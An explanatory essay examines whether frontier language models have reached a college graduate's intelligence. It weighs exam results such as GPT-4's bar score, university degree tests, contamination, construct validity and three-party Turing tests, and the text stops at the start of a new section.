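# Whether frontier language models have reached the intelligence of a well-read college graduate, and why experts disagree

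## The claim, its origins and four things it can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. Since 2023, the people who build these models, and many who write about them, have described the models' ability by comparing them with high-school pupils, undergraduates or doctoral candidates. One such comparison, the graduate claim, holds that a model is about as intelligent as a well-read college graduate. The claim dates from the period of GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023.

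Language models are first trained to predict the next token, and doing this well across enough kinds of text takes many skills. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained why in an August 2023 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. If a text reads "two plus two equals", a model must get the sum right to predict the next word reliably. If Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck takes it away while she isn't looking, the model must keep track of what Mary believes to continue the story correctly. Developers then train the model further. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this second stage improved GPT-4's factual accuracy and its adherence to the behaviour OpenAI wanted. Models don't go through school, so when people assign one a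 level of education, they are describing what the finished model can do.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. "GPT-4-class" has a fixed meaning. It refers to a model of roughly GPT-4's ability, from before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on benchmarks built for machine learning and, as OpenAI's *GPT-4* describes, on exams written for people, using the latest public papers or practice papers that it bought. Human scores are available for such exams, which probably helped make it common to describe models by level of schooling.

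Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with broad, human-like cognitive ability. There is no agreed definition or test more specific than that, which is one reason people can disagree over whether it has arrived. Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) uses the term for AI that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Amodei told Alex Kantrowitz (2025), host of the Big Technology Podcast, that the term is "totally meaningless" and sounds like marketing.

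### The school ladder, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT wrote essays and poems, did students' homework and generated convincing peer reviews of scientific papers, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. It astonished AI researchers as much as everyone else. GPT-4 followed, and within days it was compared to a school pupil. Datanami's *Media Roundup GPT-4's Big Debut* (2023) quoted Keith Peiris, co-founder of the start-up Tome, who likened it to "a smart 10th-grader", who would be fifteen or sixteen.

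In an interview that August, Amodei used an adult as the measure. Patel asked when something "kind of human level" would arrive, and Amodei answered that it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed "like a generally well educated human" during an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. Claude then seemed to him like an intern in most areas and a savant in a few. He found even that comparison awkward because chatbots answered only one question or a handful and had no long experience behind them. He also warned that a model might pass that hour-long test and still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

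The best-known version of the ladder came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler that could produce a half-coherent story and barely count to five. It likens GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil who could manage some basic poetry and arithmetic. GPT-4 is compared to a smart high-schooler because it could write code, work through competition mathematics and outscore the vast majority of high-school students on the SAT and Advanced Placement exams.

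Aschenbrenner uses his ladder to make a forecast. He measures progress in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. He expected computing power to grow 100-fold or perhaps 1,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and algorithms to become about 100 times more efficient. The upper end of that forecast is a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, about the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He argues that if the earlier step took models from preschool to high school level, another like it should make them as smart as PhDs or experts by 2027.

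The argument works only if the rungs measure a single quantity, and measure it evenly. Aschenbrenner admits that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed" but does so because he finds the analogy informative. Kannegieter objects that competent high-schoolers can do many jobs that the models of 2024 could not, such as driving a car or answering a dealership's customers without causing a scandal. Driving is a slightly unfair example for a program that handles text, but customer service is a fair one because it consists largely of text.

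Also in June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth College's engineering school and predicted "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years, as quoted by Digital Trends. Pressed for a date, she said a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. A columnist in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), objected that the phrase apparently meant a higher score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions. That description fits GPQA, a set of questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Aschenbrenner reports that people with a PhD in the relevant field score about 80 per cent on it, while PhDs from other sciences barely beat guessing after half an hour with Google. If the columnist was right, "PhD-level" meant a test score, which is an odd use of the term because people earn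 doctorates mainly by doing research.

Murati limited her prediction to specific tasks, according to the school's own account of the talk, Golec (2024), *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dropped that limit at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when he told journalists that the model felt like talking to "a PhD level expert in any topic", as Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) reports. A month earlier, Elon Musk had claimed that his company's Grok was "better than PhD level in everything". The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports both remarks, along with the doubts of Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI, who said that models only mimic human reasoning and that the launch might be "mostly marketing". Altman's comparison to a PhD rests on how a conversation feels, while Murati's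 was about performance on specific tasks.

Amodei has also changed the level he assigns to roughly the same models. In Lex Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, published in November 2024, he put the previous year's models at undergraduate level, though he said people could quibble about which tasks. Eight months later, he told Kantrowitz that models had been at the level of a smart high-school student "a couple years ago", apparently referring to roughly the same models. In February 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said models had progressed from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of PhD and professional work. He added that they were already beyond that in code and that the frontier was "a little bit uneven".

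| Speaker | Date | Earlier models | GPT-4, or the models of about 2023 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keith Peiris | March 2023 | GPT-3.5: sixth-grader | Smart 10th-grader | Datanami |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | GPT-3: elementary-school pupil | Smart high-schooler | Situational Awareness |
| Mira Murati | June 2024 | GPT-3: toddler | Smart high-schooler | Digital Trends |
| Dario Amodei | November 2024 | Models of 2022: high-school student | Undergraduate | Fridman |
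| Dario Amodei | July 2025 | "Barely coherent" | Smart high-school student | Kantrowitz |
| Sam Altman | August 2025 | GPT-3: high-school student | College student | BBC |

These speakers place GPT-4 anywhere from tenth grade to college, and GPT-3 anywhere from toddler to high-school student. The range for GPT-3 alone is about as wide as the largest gap any of them puts between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the scale is too imprecise to support a forecast like Aschenbrenner's. Test results don't make it more precise. Popular Science's *GPT-3 is pretty good at taking the SATs* describes a study by psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which GPT-3, the model Murati placed at toddler level, outscored a group of 40 undergraduates on a series of reasoning questions.

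That study gave the press an early comparison with college students, though only on one kind of question. Amodei was the first of these speakers to use "undergraduate" for a general level of ability, in a retrospective remark in November 2024. The exact phrase "well-read college graduate" has no traceable author. The closest phrase is "generally well educated human", which Amodei used in 2023 in a forecast about future models.

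### Four readings

A person who says a model is as intelligent as a graduate may mean any of four things, and different evidence bears on each.

The narrowest meaning is that the model answers exam questions as well as a graduate does. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Bryan Caplan, an economist who had doubted an earlier success of the model, gave it the midterm from his new undergraduate course. Because the course was new, he had set no earlier exams for it that GPT-4 could have seen in training. GPT-4 earned an A and the top score. One exam from one course is weak evidence, but the result agrees with OpenAI's results on a wide range of exams. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the problems on those exams during training, which Caplan's test was meant to avoid, but it believed its results were representative.

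The claim can also mean that the model converses like a graduate. Amodei used this standard in 2023, and Altman used it in 2025 with a higher degree. The person talking to the model judges it, so the result depends on what that person thinks to ask and how long they talk. Whether Amodei's forecast came true therefore depends on how one sets up the test.

A more demanding reading is that the model has a graduate's range of mental abilities: remembering, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, noticing its own mistakes, and keeping to a plan. Graduates differ in all of these, but someone strong in one is rarely helpless in another. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that models were perhaps already superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, but were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems. He had once thought of intelligence as a single scale but no longer did.

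Aschenbrenner and Kannegieter disagree about what such gaps mean. Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 already had most of the "raw intelligence" and that its missing abilities came from obvious handicaps, such as a lack of tools, that engineers would remove. Kannegieter took the same gaps as a sign that models and people should not be placed on the same scale at all. He observed that a typical high-schooler cannot write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to recommend glue for thickening pizza sauce. Later models could settle part of this disagreement, in Aschenbrenner's favour if the gaps close as developers add tools and training, or in Kannegieter's if new gaps keep appearing in tasks people find easy.

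In the last reading, the claim means that the model can do the work a graduate is hired for, and can learn it. Amodei gave Patel two reasons why an educated-sounding model might fall short. A system better than the average person at every task may still do little to speed up the thousand best experts in a field, and firms take time to work out how to use even a clever chatbot. Learning is a further difficulty. Patel complained that with a language model "you're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box". When Kantrowitz put this to Amodei, he replied that models do absorb information within a conversation, and that ten million Nobel laureates who could read no new textbooks would still make many breakthroughs in biology. They surely would, but that shows only that such a system would be useful, and an employer who hires a graduate expects someone who gets better at the job.

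Passing a law exam does not show that a language model can do a lawyer's job. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. In the same period, Kannegieter recounts, lawyers submitted briefs citing cases that a language model had made up. An examiner checks a candidate's answers, but a junior lawyer has to find the authorities, confirm that they are real and stand behind them, and would soon lose the job for inventing precedents. Kannegieter does not say which model produced the false citations, so the case does not measure how often GPT-4 failed in this way. It does show that the fluent recall of law that earns marks in an exam can coexist with a fault that would disqualify a candidate from the work. OpenAI's report also separates test results from practical ability, claiming human-level performance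 on professional and academic benchmarks for a model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

The claim about GPT-4 is now only of historical interest. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported that GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases across tasks from more than 40 occupations. That is the developer's own evaluation, and matching experts in half the cases falls some way short of doing a whole job. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that models were writing 90 per cent of the lines of code at Anthropic, but called this "a very weak criterion" of how much of an engineer's work they had taken over. As of late 2026, models solve problems in research mathematics that hardly any graduate could. Little doubt remains that a frontier model can pass a graduate's written examinations. People still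 dispute whether a high score means the same thing for a model as for a person, whether such uneven abilities amount to any one level, and whether a model can hold down a graduate's job and improve at it over months, as a new employee does.

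## Examinations written for people

Employers and licensing boards treat examination results as evidence of broad ability. A firm that hires someone with a good law degree expects her to read contracts closely, notice gaps in an argument and learn unfamiliar areas of law when a case requires it. Much of the support for the graduate claim applies the same reasoning to language models, inferring that a model with a high score on an examination has the broad ability that such a score indicates in people.

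The conclusion doesn't follow from those two premises, because the link between score and ability is a fact about people and the conclusion is about a model. The argument must also assume that whatever connects the score with the ability in people connects them in the model. Most of the early dispute over GPT-4 was about the scores, which are easier to check than this assumption. But the assumption matters more, and higher scores do little to support it.

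### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4's results in OpenAI's technical report vary widely between exams. The best known is a score around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compares this with OpenAI's figures for exams that depend on writing. GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, between the 14th and 44th on the one in English language, and at about the 54th on the writing section of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on any of the three. Taken at face value, these results mean that GPT-4 writes about literature worse than most high-school students who take the Advanced Placement exam, but does better than most would-be lawyers on a bar exam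 that is half essays.

A percentile compares a score with the scores of a particular group, so it changes when the group does. The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays and other written tasks. OpenAI reported a score of 298 for GPT-4, well above the 270 that most states using the exam require. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report gives no source for the 90th-percentile figure. Martínez found a possible source in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. In a footnote, they wrote that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting.

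Illinois used to publish charts of this kind for a similar exam of its own. Its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than July's candidates. On the latest July chart that Martínez could find, GPT-4's score is only at the 68th percentile. Some of July's candidates are repeating the exam too, so he also estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time candidates and among those who passed. For these estimates, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average from official data and worked out the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate.

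| Group compared with GPT-4 | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile overall among those who passed, not the 45th, but the difference hardly matters. The best comparison for the claim about college graduates is probably with first-time candidates, most of whom have recently finished law school. GPT-4 was somewhat above average in that group. Among those who passed, it was about average overall and near the bottom in writing, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work.

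GPT-4's essay score is doubtful. Official graders follow a detailed guide for each question and practise on a common set of essays until their marks agree. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays reported no such guide or training, and compared its answers with sample good answers from Maryland. Martínez calculates that if the essays deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile for writing among first-time candidates. It would still have passed the exam overall.

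He had no such trouble with the multiple-choice half. When he ran it again, GPT-4 answered 75.6 per cent of the questions correctly, almost exactly the original result. He then varied the instructions. Accuracy was 70.9 per cent when the prompt simply asked for an answer, and 79.5 per cent when it also described the task and gave worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates, so GPT-4's percentile depends on the prompt as well as the comparison group.

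The researchers who produced the original score reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their paper had argued that because several people reviewed the essay marking, an error large enough to turn a pass into a fail was unlikely. That is a fair defence of the pass, and Martínez accepts that GPT-4 passed. The 90th percentile needs a separate defence because it depends on comparing GPT-4 mainly with people who had failed the exam before.

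### GPT-4 as a student

A bar exam takes two days, but a degree takes years and includes coursework, projects and often practical work. Three studies tested GPT-4 on parts of real degrees in 2023 and early 2024.

For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology degree examinations at the University of Reading, in England. In the summer of 2023, they used 33 invented student accounts to submit 63 scripts across five modules, while real students submitted 1,134. All five examinations were take-home papers, of which three required short answers and two required a 1,500-word essay. The researchers put each question into a standard prompt and submitted GPT-4's answers almost unedited. The markers did not know about the study.

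Markers flagged only four of GPT-4's 63 scripts for any poor practice or misconduct, so 94 per cent passed as students' work. GPT-4's grades were on average about half a degree class higher than the students', or roughly five percentage points. Scarfe and colleagues also drew random groups of student scripts, each the same size as GPT-4's group in that module, and compared the median grades. GPT-4's group had the higher median in 83.4 per cent of draws. In the one final-year module the figure was only 19 per cent, but it was based on three essays.

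The students are an awkward comparison group because they worked at home with books and the internet, and the researchers suspect that many also used AI, although the rules forbade it. GPT-4's answers may therefore have been compared with answers written partly by AI. Such cheating would probably have narrowed GPT-4's lead in the first- and second-year modules. The study tested the university's defences against AI cheating, and its result on that is clear, but it is weaker evidence of how GPT-4 compares with an unaided psychology student.

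*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from the exams, assignments and exercises of 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. GPT-4 answered each question in response to eight different prompts, ranging from a plain request for the answer to instructions to criticise and revise its first attempt. The plain request produced correct answers 55.9 per cent of the time. Taking the most common of the eight answers raised this to 65.8 per cent. At least one of the eight was correct for 85.1 per cent of the questions, but the model did not pick out the correct one, so this figure shows what a student who can recognise a right answer might get from GPT-4.

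Whether such scores would earn a degree depends on the pass mark. At 50 per cent, GPT-4 would have passed 89 per cent of the courses on their multiple-choice questions and 77 per cent on their open questions. At 70 per cent, it would have passed 38 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 graded most of the open answers itself, but teaching staff regraded a sample and gave only slightly lower marks on average.

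The EPFL questions also leave out much of what students do. The researchers excluded about 57 per cent of the material they first collected, including every question with a diagram or graph. They also left out laboratory work and projects, which count towards the grade in many of the courses, because these have no single correct answer.

For *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, Pimbblet and Morrell (2024) gave GPT-4 all the assessed work of the three-year physics degree at the University of Hull, where they teach. They helped it as much as a student skilled at cheating could, by rewording questions, dividing long ones into steps and describing diagrams in words. They also marked the answers themselves, so the results are probably close to the best that GPT-4 could have done. It would have earned an upper second, the second-highest class of British degree, if the university had waived the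 compulsory laboratory work and the spoken examination on the final project, both of which GPT-4 failed.

A text program cannot set up an experiment, but the university does not accept high marks on written papers as proof that a human student can do so either. It therefore makes laboratory work compulsory. The argument's first premise, that a person's score indicates wider ability, holds only up to a point. Bar exam scores are also a limited guide to ability. Martínez points out that the exam covers general legal principles and not the law of any particular state, and that candidates have no professional reason to aim for more than a pass.

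Oddly, GPT-4 did better in Hull's final-year exams than in the first-year ones. Its exam marks averaged 44.5 per cent across the four first-year modules with a final examination and 77 per cent across the four final-year modules with one. It scored 36 per cent in the first-year classical mechanics exam and 83 per cent in the exam for a final-year module on matter at extremes, which includes superconductivity and particle physics. The EPFL study found a smaller difference in the same direction. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, GPT-4 passed every core course tested in the computer science master's programme but 92 per cent of those in the bachelor's. Borges and colleagues link this to the type of question. The bachelor's courses in their sample contain more mathematical derivations, which GPT-4 did badly, while the master's courses contain more text and programming.

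Some of the first-year questions at Hull involved diagrams that GPT-4 could not read directly, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the pattern counts against ranking a model by school year. A student who does well in the third year of a physics degree has almost certainly mastered the first-year material, because later courses build on earlier ones. GPT-4 had not mastered that material, despite its final-year marks.

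### The same kinds of papers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeated some of these tests with GPT-4's successors. At the University of Maryland, Andrew Blair-Stanek and other law professors have tested models on the final exams they wrote for their students, grading both on the same curve. In three semesters, the models went from mediocre to near the top of the class. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, would have received grades between B+ and D. In the spring of 2025, the professors tested o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) lists o3's grades as three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B.

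The improvement then seems to have stopped, at least on these exams. In the spring of 2026 the professors tested GPT-5.5 at an even higher reasoning setting. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports two A+s, five grades in the A range and a B+. These results are not clearly better than o3's, and the professors think they may even be slightly worse after accounting for the reasons behind o3's lowest grades. They also warn that the sample is small. Law school grades cannot show improvement beyond an A+, but GPT-5.5 earned that grade on only two exams and had room to do better on the others.

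The gain is larger in finance. The Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, which investment professionals take, has three levels of examination. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested models from late 2025 on mock exams, and all the latest ones passed every level. GPT-5 scored 94.3 per cent on the second level, compared with about 57 per cent for GPT-4. The study concludes that such models "surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level financial analysts".

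That conclusion is a clear example of the argument from examinations, which holds that because the models passed the test analysts take, they have the expertise analysts need. The evidence is a set of answers to mock exams, but an analyst also has to find out which figures a company has left out of its accounts and persuade a client to act on the findings. Mock exams hardly test these skills, so concluding that the models lack them would be equally hasty.

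### Questions a model has seen before

A model may do well on an examination because its training data contained the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. This can easily happen by accident, because developers collect text from across the web, which is full of past papers, sample answers and students' discussions of both. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of its exam problems in training. According to the science journalist Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, OpenAI also acknowledged that the training data included parts of two benchmarks. Outsiders can rarely check such statements, because developers disclose little about what they train on.

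The simplest case is an exam question that appears word for word in the training data. A question may also differ from one in the data only in its names and numbers, which a search for matching text can miss. Students are also free to practise on past papers, but they have time for perhaps a few dozen and must rely on their understanding of the subject for anything those papers don't cover. A model trained on much of what people have published about the subject will face far fewer questions that are unlike anything in its training. Martínez makes a related argument that GPT-4 had absorbed so much legal text that it in effect took the bar exam with the books open, while people take it without books.

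Checking a model's working sometimes reveals that it has memorised an answer. Nouha Dziri, of the Allen Institute for AI, and her colleagues asked GPT-4 and two earlier models to multiply numbers and checked each intermediate step. As Ananya recounts, they found that some wrong calculations ended in correct products, which suggests that the models had sometimes recalled the result. Accuracy was perfect for small numbers and collapsed for numbers of four or five digits. People who have learned long multiplication may make more mistakes with large numbers, but they still know how to apply the method.

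The best defence against contamination is to write a new exam. GPT-4 earned an A on one such exam, Bryan Caplan's economics midterm. The Maryland law exams are a stronger case because they cover eight subjects and the professors graded the answers themselves, independently of OpenAI. o3 applied the law it had learned to new facts well enough to earn top grades in other subjects, but its worst grade came in administrative law, because its training data ended before the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a central precedent on how far courts should defer to government agencies. A student who had attended the course would have known about the change.

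The most impressive results are in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for pupils who have not yet started university, sets six new problems every July and requires full proofs, so candidates cannot guess or eliminate wrong options. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores on that year's problems. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's solutions. Former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded OpenAI's, so its score was not official. Two years earlier, Dario Amodei had said that models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems.

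Prior exposure to the questions cannot explain these Olympiad results, so they rule out the crudest version of the objection, that models only repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence of ability in subjects that have neither proofs to check nor a large supply of practice problems with known solutions. Even for people, a gold medal in mathematics is mainly evidence of exceptional mathematical talent and shows little about other abilities.

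Models do not always score well on new questions. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote or assembled sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems that appear in no public source and gave them to 38 models. Each problem describes a situation, such as a monopolist facing a price ceiling, and has one correct answer that takes several steps to reach. The models answered 58.7 per cent correctly on average, with scores ranging from 27.4 to 83.4 per cent. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded the answers, but a second model regraded a sample and agreed with it 97.6 per cent of the time.

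The average covers weak models as well as strong ones, and Akimitsu ran all of them at their default settings, so some models that can reason at length answered without doing so. The average therefore understates what the best models of 2026 can do. The top score is more relevant to the claim that models match a college graduate, and it would be a good mark for many economics students. It is still noticeably below the near-perfect marks on the early levels of the mock finance papers, but the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to contamination.

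### What a score means when a model earns it

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An examination in contract law is valid if people who score well on it understand contracts. Validity depends on who takes the test, so an examination that works well for law students may not work for a person or language model that prepares differently.

For students, the link between exam scores and wider ability depends on how they earn the scores. No student can memorise an answer to every question that an examiner might ask, so the practical way to pass is to learn the subject. Years of attending lectures, misreading cases and finding out why arguments failed also teach skills that the exam never tests, such as knowing when to look something up. The examiner can leave these skills out because students who have the tested skills usually have them too. Arvind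 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected soon after GPT-4's release that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skill. That flaw is tolerable for human candidates, but it matters more for a model trained on an enormous amount of text, because the exam tests what the model is best at and leaves its other skills untested.

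Models can also do well on a test by using shortcuts instead of the ability it is meant to measure. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested common sense by asking a program to decide what a pronoun referred to. For example, if a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, "it" means the roof. Ananya describes an experiment in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the sentences into nonsense that no person could be expected to answer. A model that had done well on the original test still got at least 60 per cent right, where guessing would give 50 at most. It must have been using something other than common sense, perhaps the fact that people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees. That model was much weaker than GPT-4, but on any test a model may reach the correct answer in a way the examiner didn't consider, because examiners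 usually think only of how a person would reach it.

There is also direct evidence that models can have one ability without another that accompanies it in people. Dziri and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models answer questions about AI-generated text and images, and the models often got them wrong. As Dziri told Ananya, people need to understand something before they can write correctly about it. Essay examinations rely on this connection. Markers infer from a good essay that the writer understands the topic, because they have rarely met anyone who could write one without understanding it.

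WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) asked ChatGPT for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. Six of the ten broke the rule, including "skater" and "market". When asked which words were wrong, ChatGPT named three that fitted the rule and missed two that did not. Its corrected list still had four wrong words. The magazine asked whether a program that could pass the bar exam but not do this was really "smarter" than people. Spelling is a poor test of a model's reasoning, because models process tokens rather than letters. The example better supports the narrower claim that a high examination score did not predict mistakes that a person with the same score would almost never make.

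Akimitsu's economics problems test the same thing more thoroughly, and on current models. Each problem had a second version with an added passage, typically about 37 words long, that sounded relevant but did not change the correct answer. Someone who understands the problem can ignore the passage. Adding it lowered the models' accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason at length by default lost as much accuracy as models that cannot. On average, the models also rated the altered problems as easier than the originals.

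Irrelevant information misleads students too, which is why examiners sometimes put it in. Akimitsu compared models only with one another, so the results don't show how many points graduate students would have lost. The experiment does show that scores on clean, well-posed questions overstate how well a model will perform when a question includes irrelevant details, as most questions at work do. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation on the clean problems, 62.2 per cent of the answers were correct and the reasoning matched the reference solution in 57.9 per cent. The two figures are close, so these models mostly reached right answers by valid methods, unlike the earlier ones in multiplication.

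Elazar takes the strict view that a model's success on a test shows only that it does well on that test. Applied consistently, this would rule out drawing general conclusions from any examination, including those that people sit. It is more workable to ask what else improved when the scores did. Between GPT-4 and the models of 2025, marks rose in both law and finance, and the models could not have achieved the rise on the law finals, at least, by memorising the paper. Gains across such different subjects are hard to explain by tricks that work on only one test, and they make it likely that something more general improved. But both are written examinations with all the necessary information on the page. Noah Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, complained to WIRED in 2023 about people "too easily taking a notion about humans and transferring it over to machines". Examiners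 can address his complaint by separately testing the abilities they normally take for granted.

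## Holding a conversation like an educated person

Prepared material helps less in a conversation than in an exam with fixed questions, because the questioner can press on a weak answer, change the subject or go back to something from ten minutes earlier. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machines based on conversation in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

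Turing started from a party game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's written questions. The interrogator tries to work out which of them is the woman, while the man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the usual modern version, called the Turing test, a person and a machine both claim to be human, and the interrogator has to pick the person.

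Turing believed that questions and answers could reach almost any field of human activity, so a machine that played his imitation game well would need wide abilities. He treated success as enough to show intelligence but did not require it, since a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly. He left the details vague, and Melanie Mitchell told Communications of the ACM that he meant the game as a way to think about machine intelligence, not as a well-defined test. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his best-known figures, five minutes of questioning and a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification, come from a forecast about machines around the year 2000 and are not his criterion for success.

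The game also doesn't specify how educated the human participant must be. A machine succeeds if interrogators can't tell it from that person, who may be a professor or a teenager.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

Many researchers simplify the game by giving each player a single partner. *Who are you?* describes one such test, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of those against a model. Players can do badly in this version by assuming that every partner is human. Turing's three-party version prevents that, because the interrogator talks to both candidates at once and knows that exactly one is a machine. This version is also usually harder for the machine. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators identified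 the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first success in the three-party version. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a replication with longer games. For the original study, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego (average age 21) and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research (average age 39). Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human being questioned. The interrogator exchanged text messages with both candidates on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose one as the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

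The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. They told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background information such as recent news. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and Llama to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona because it had done best of five prompts in a trial.

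The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Pure guessing would produce 50 per cent.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
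| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Without the persona, they picked it half as often, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

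Jones and Bergen argue that the persona doesn't invalidate the result, because every program needs instructions and a language model without any would identify itself as an AI. That seems right as a defence of the pass, but the people who wrote the persona still deserve some of the credit. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

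For the graduate claim, the character matters more than who wrote it. GPT-4.5 passed as a shy nineteen-year-old. Interrogators chatted about daily life or personal details in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they did consider knowledge, they often counted it against a candidate. One of the most reliable reasons for a verdict was that the candidate did not know something any AI would know. To pass, a model therefore has to hide much of what a graduate would be proud of knowing. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is. The 73 per cent figure is good evidence that GPT-4.5 is humanlike, but almost no evidence about whether it could discuss a novel or a tax proposal as a graduate would.

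### Longer games and better-informed judges

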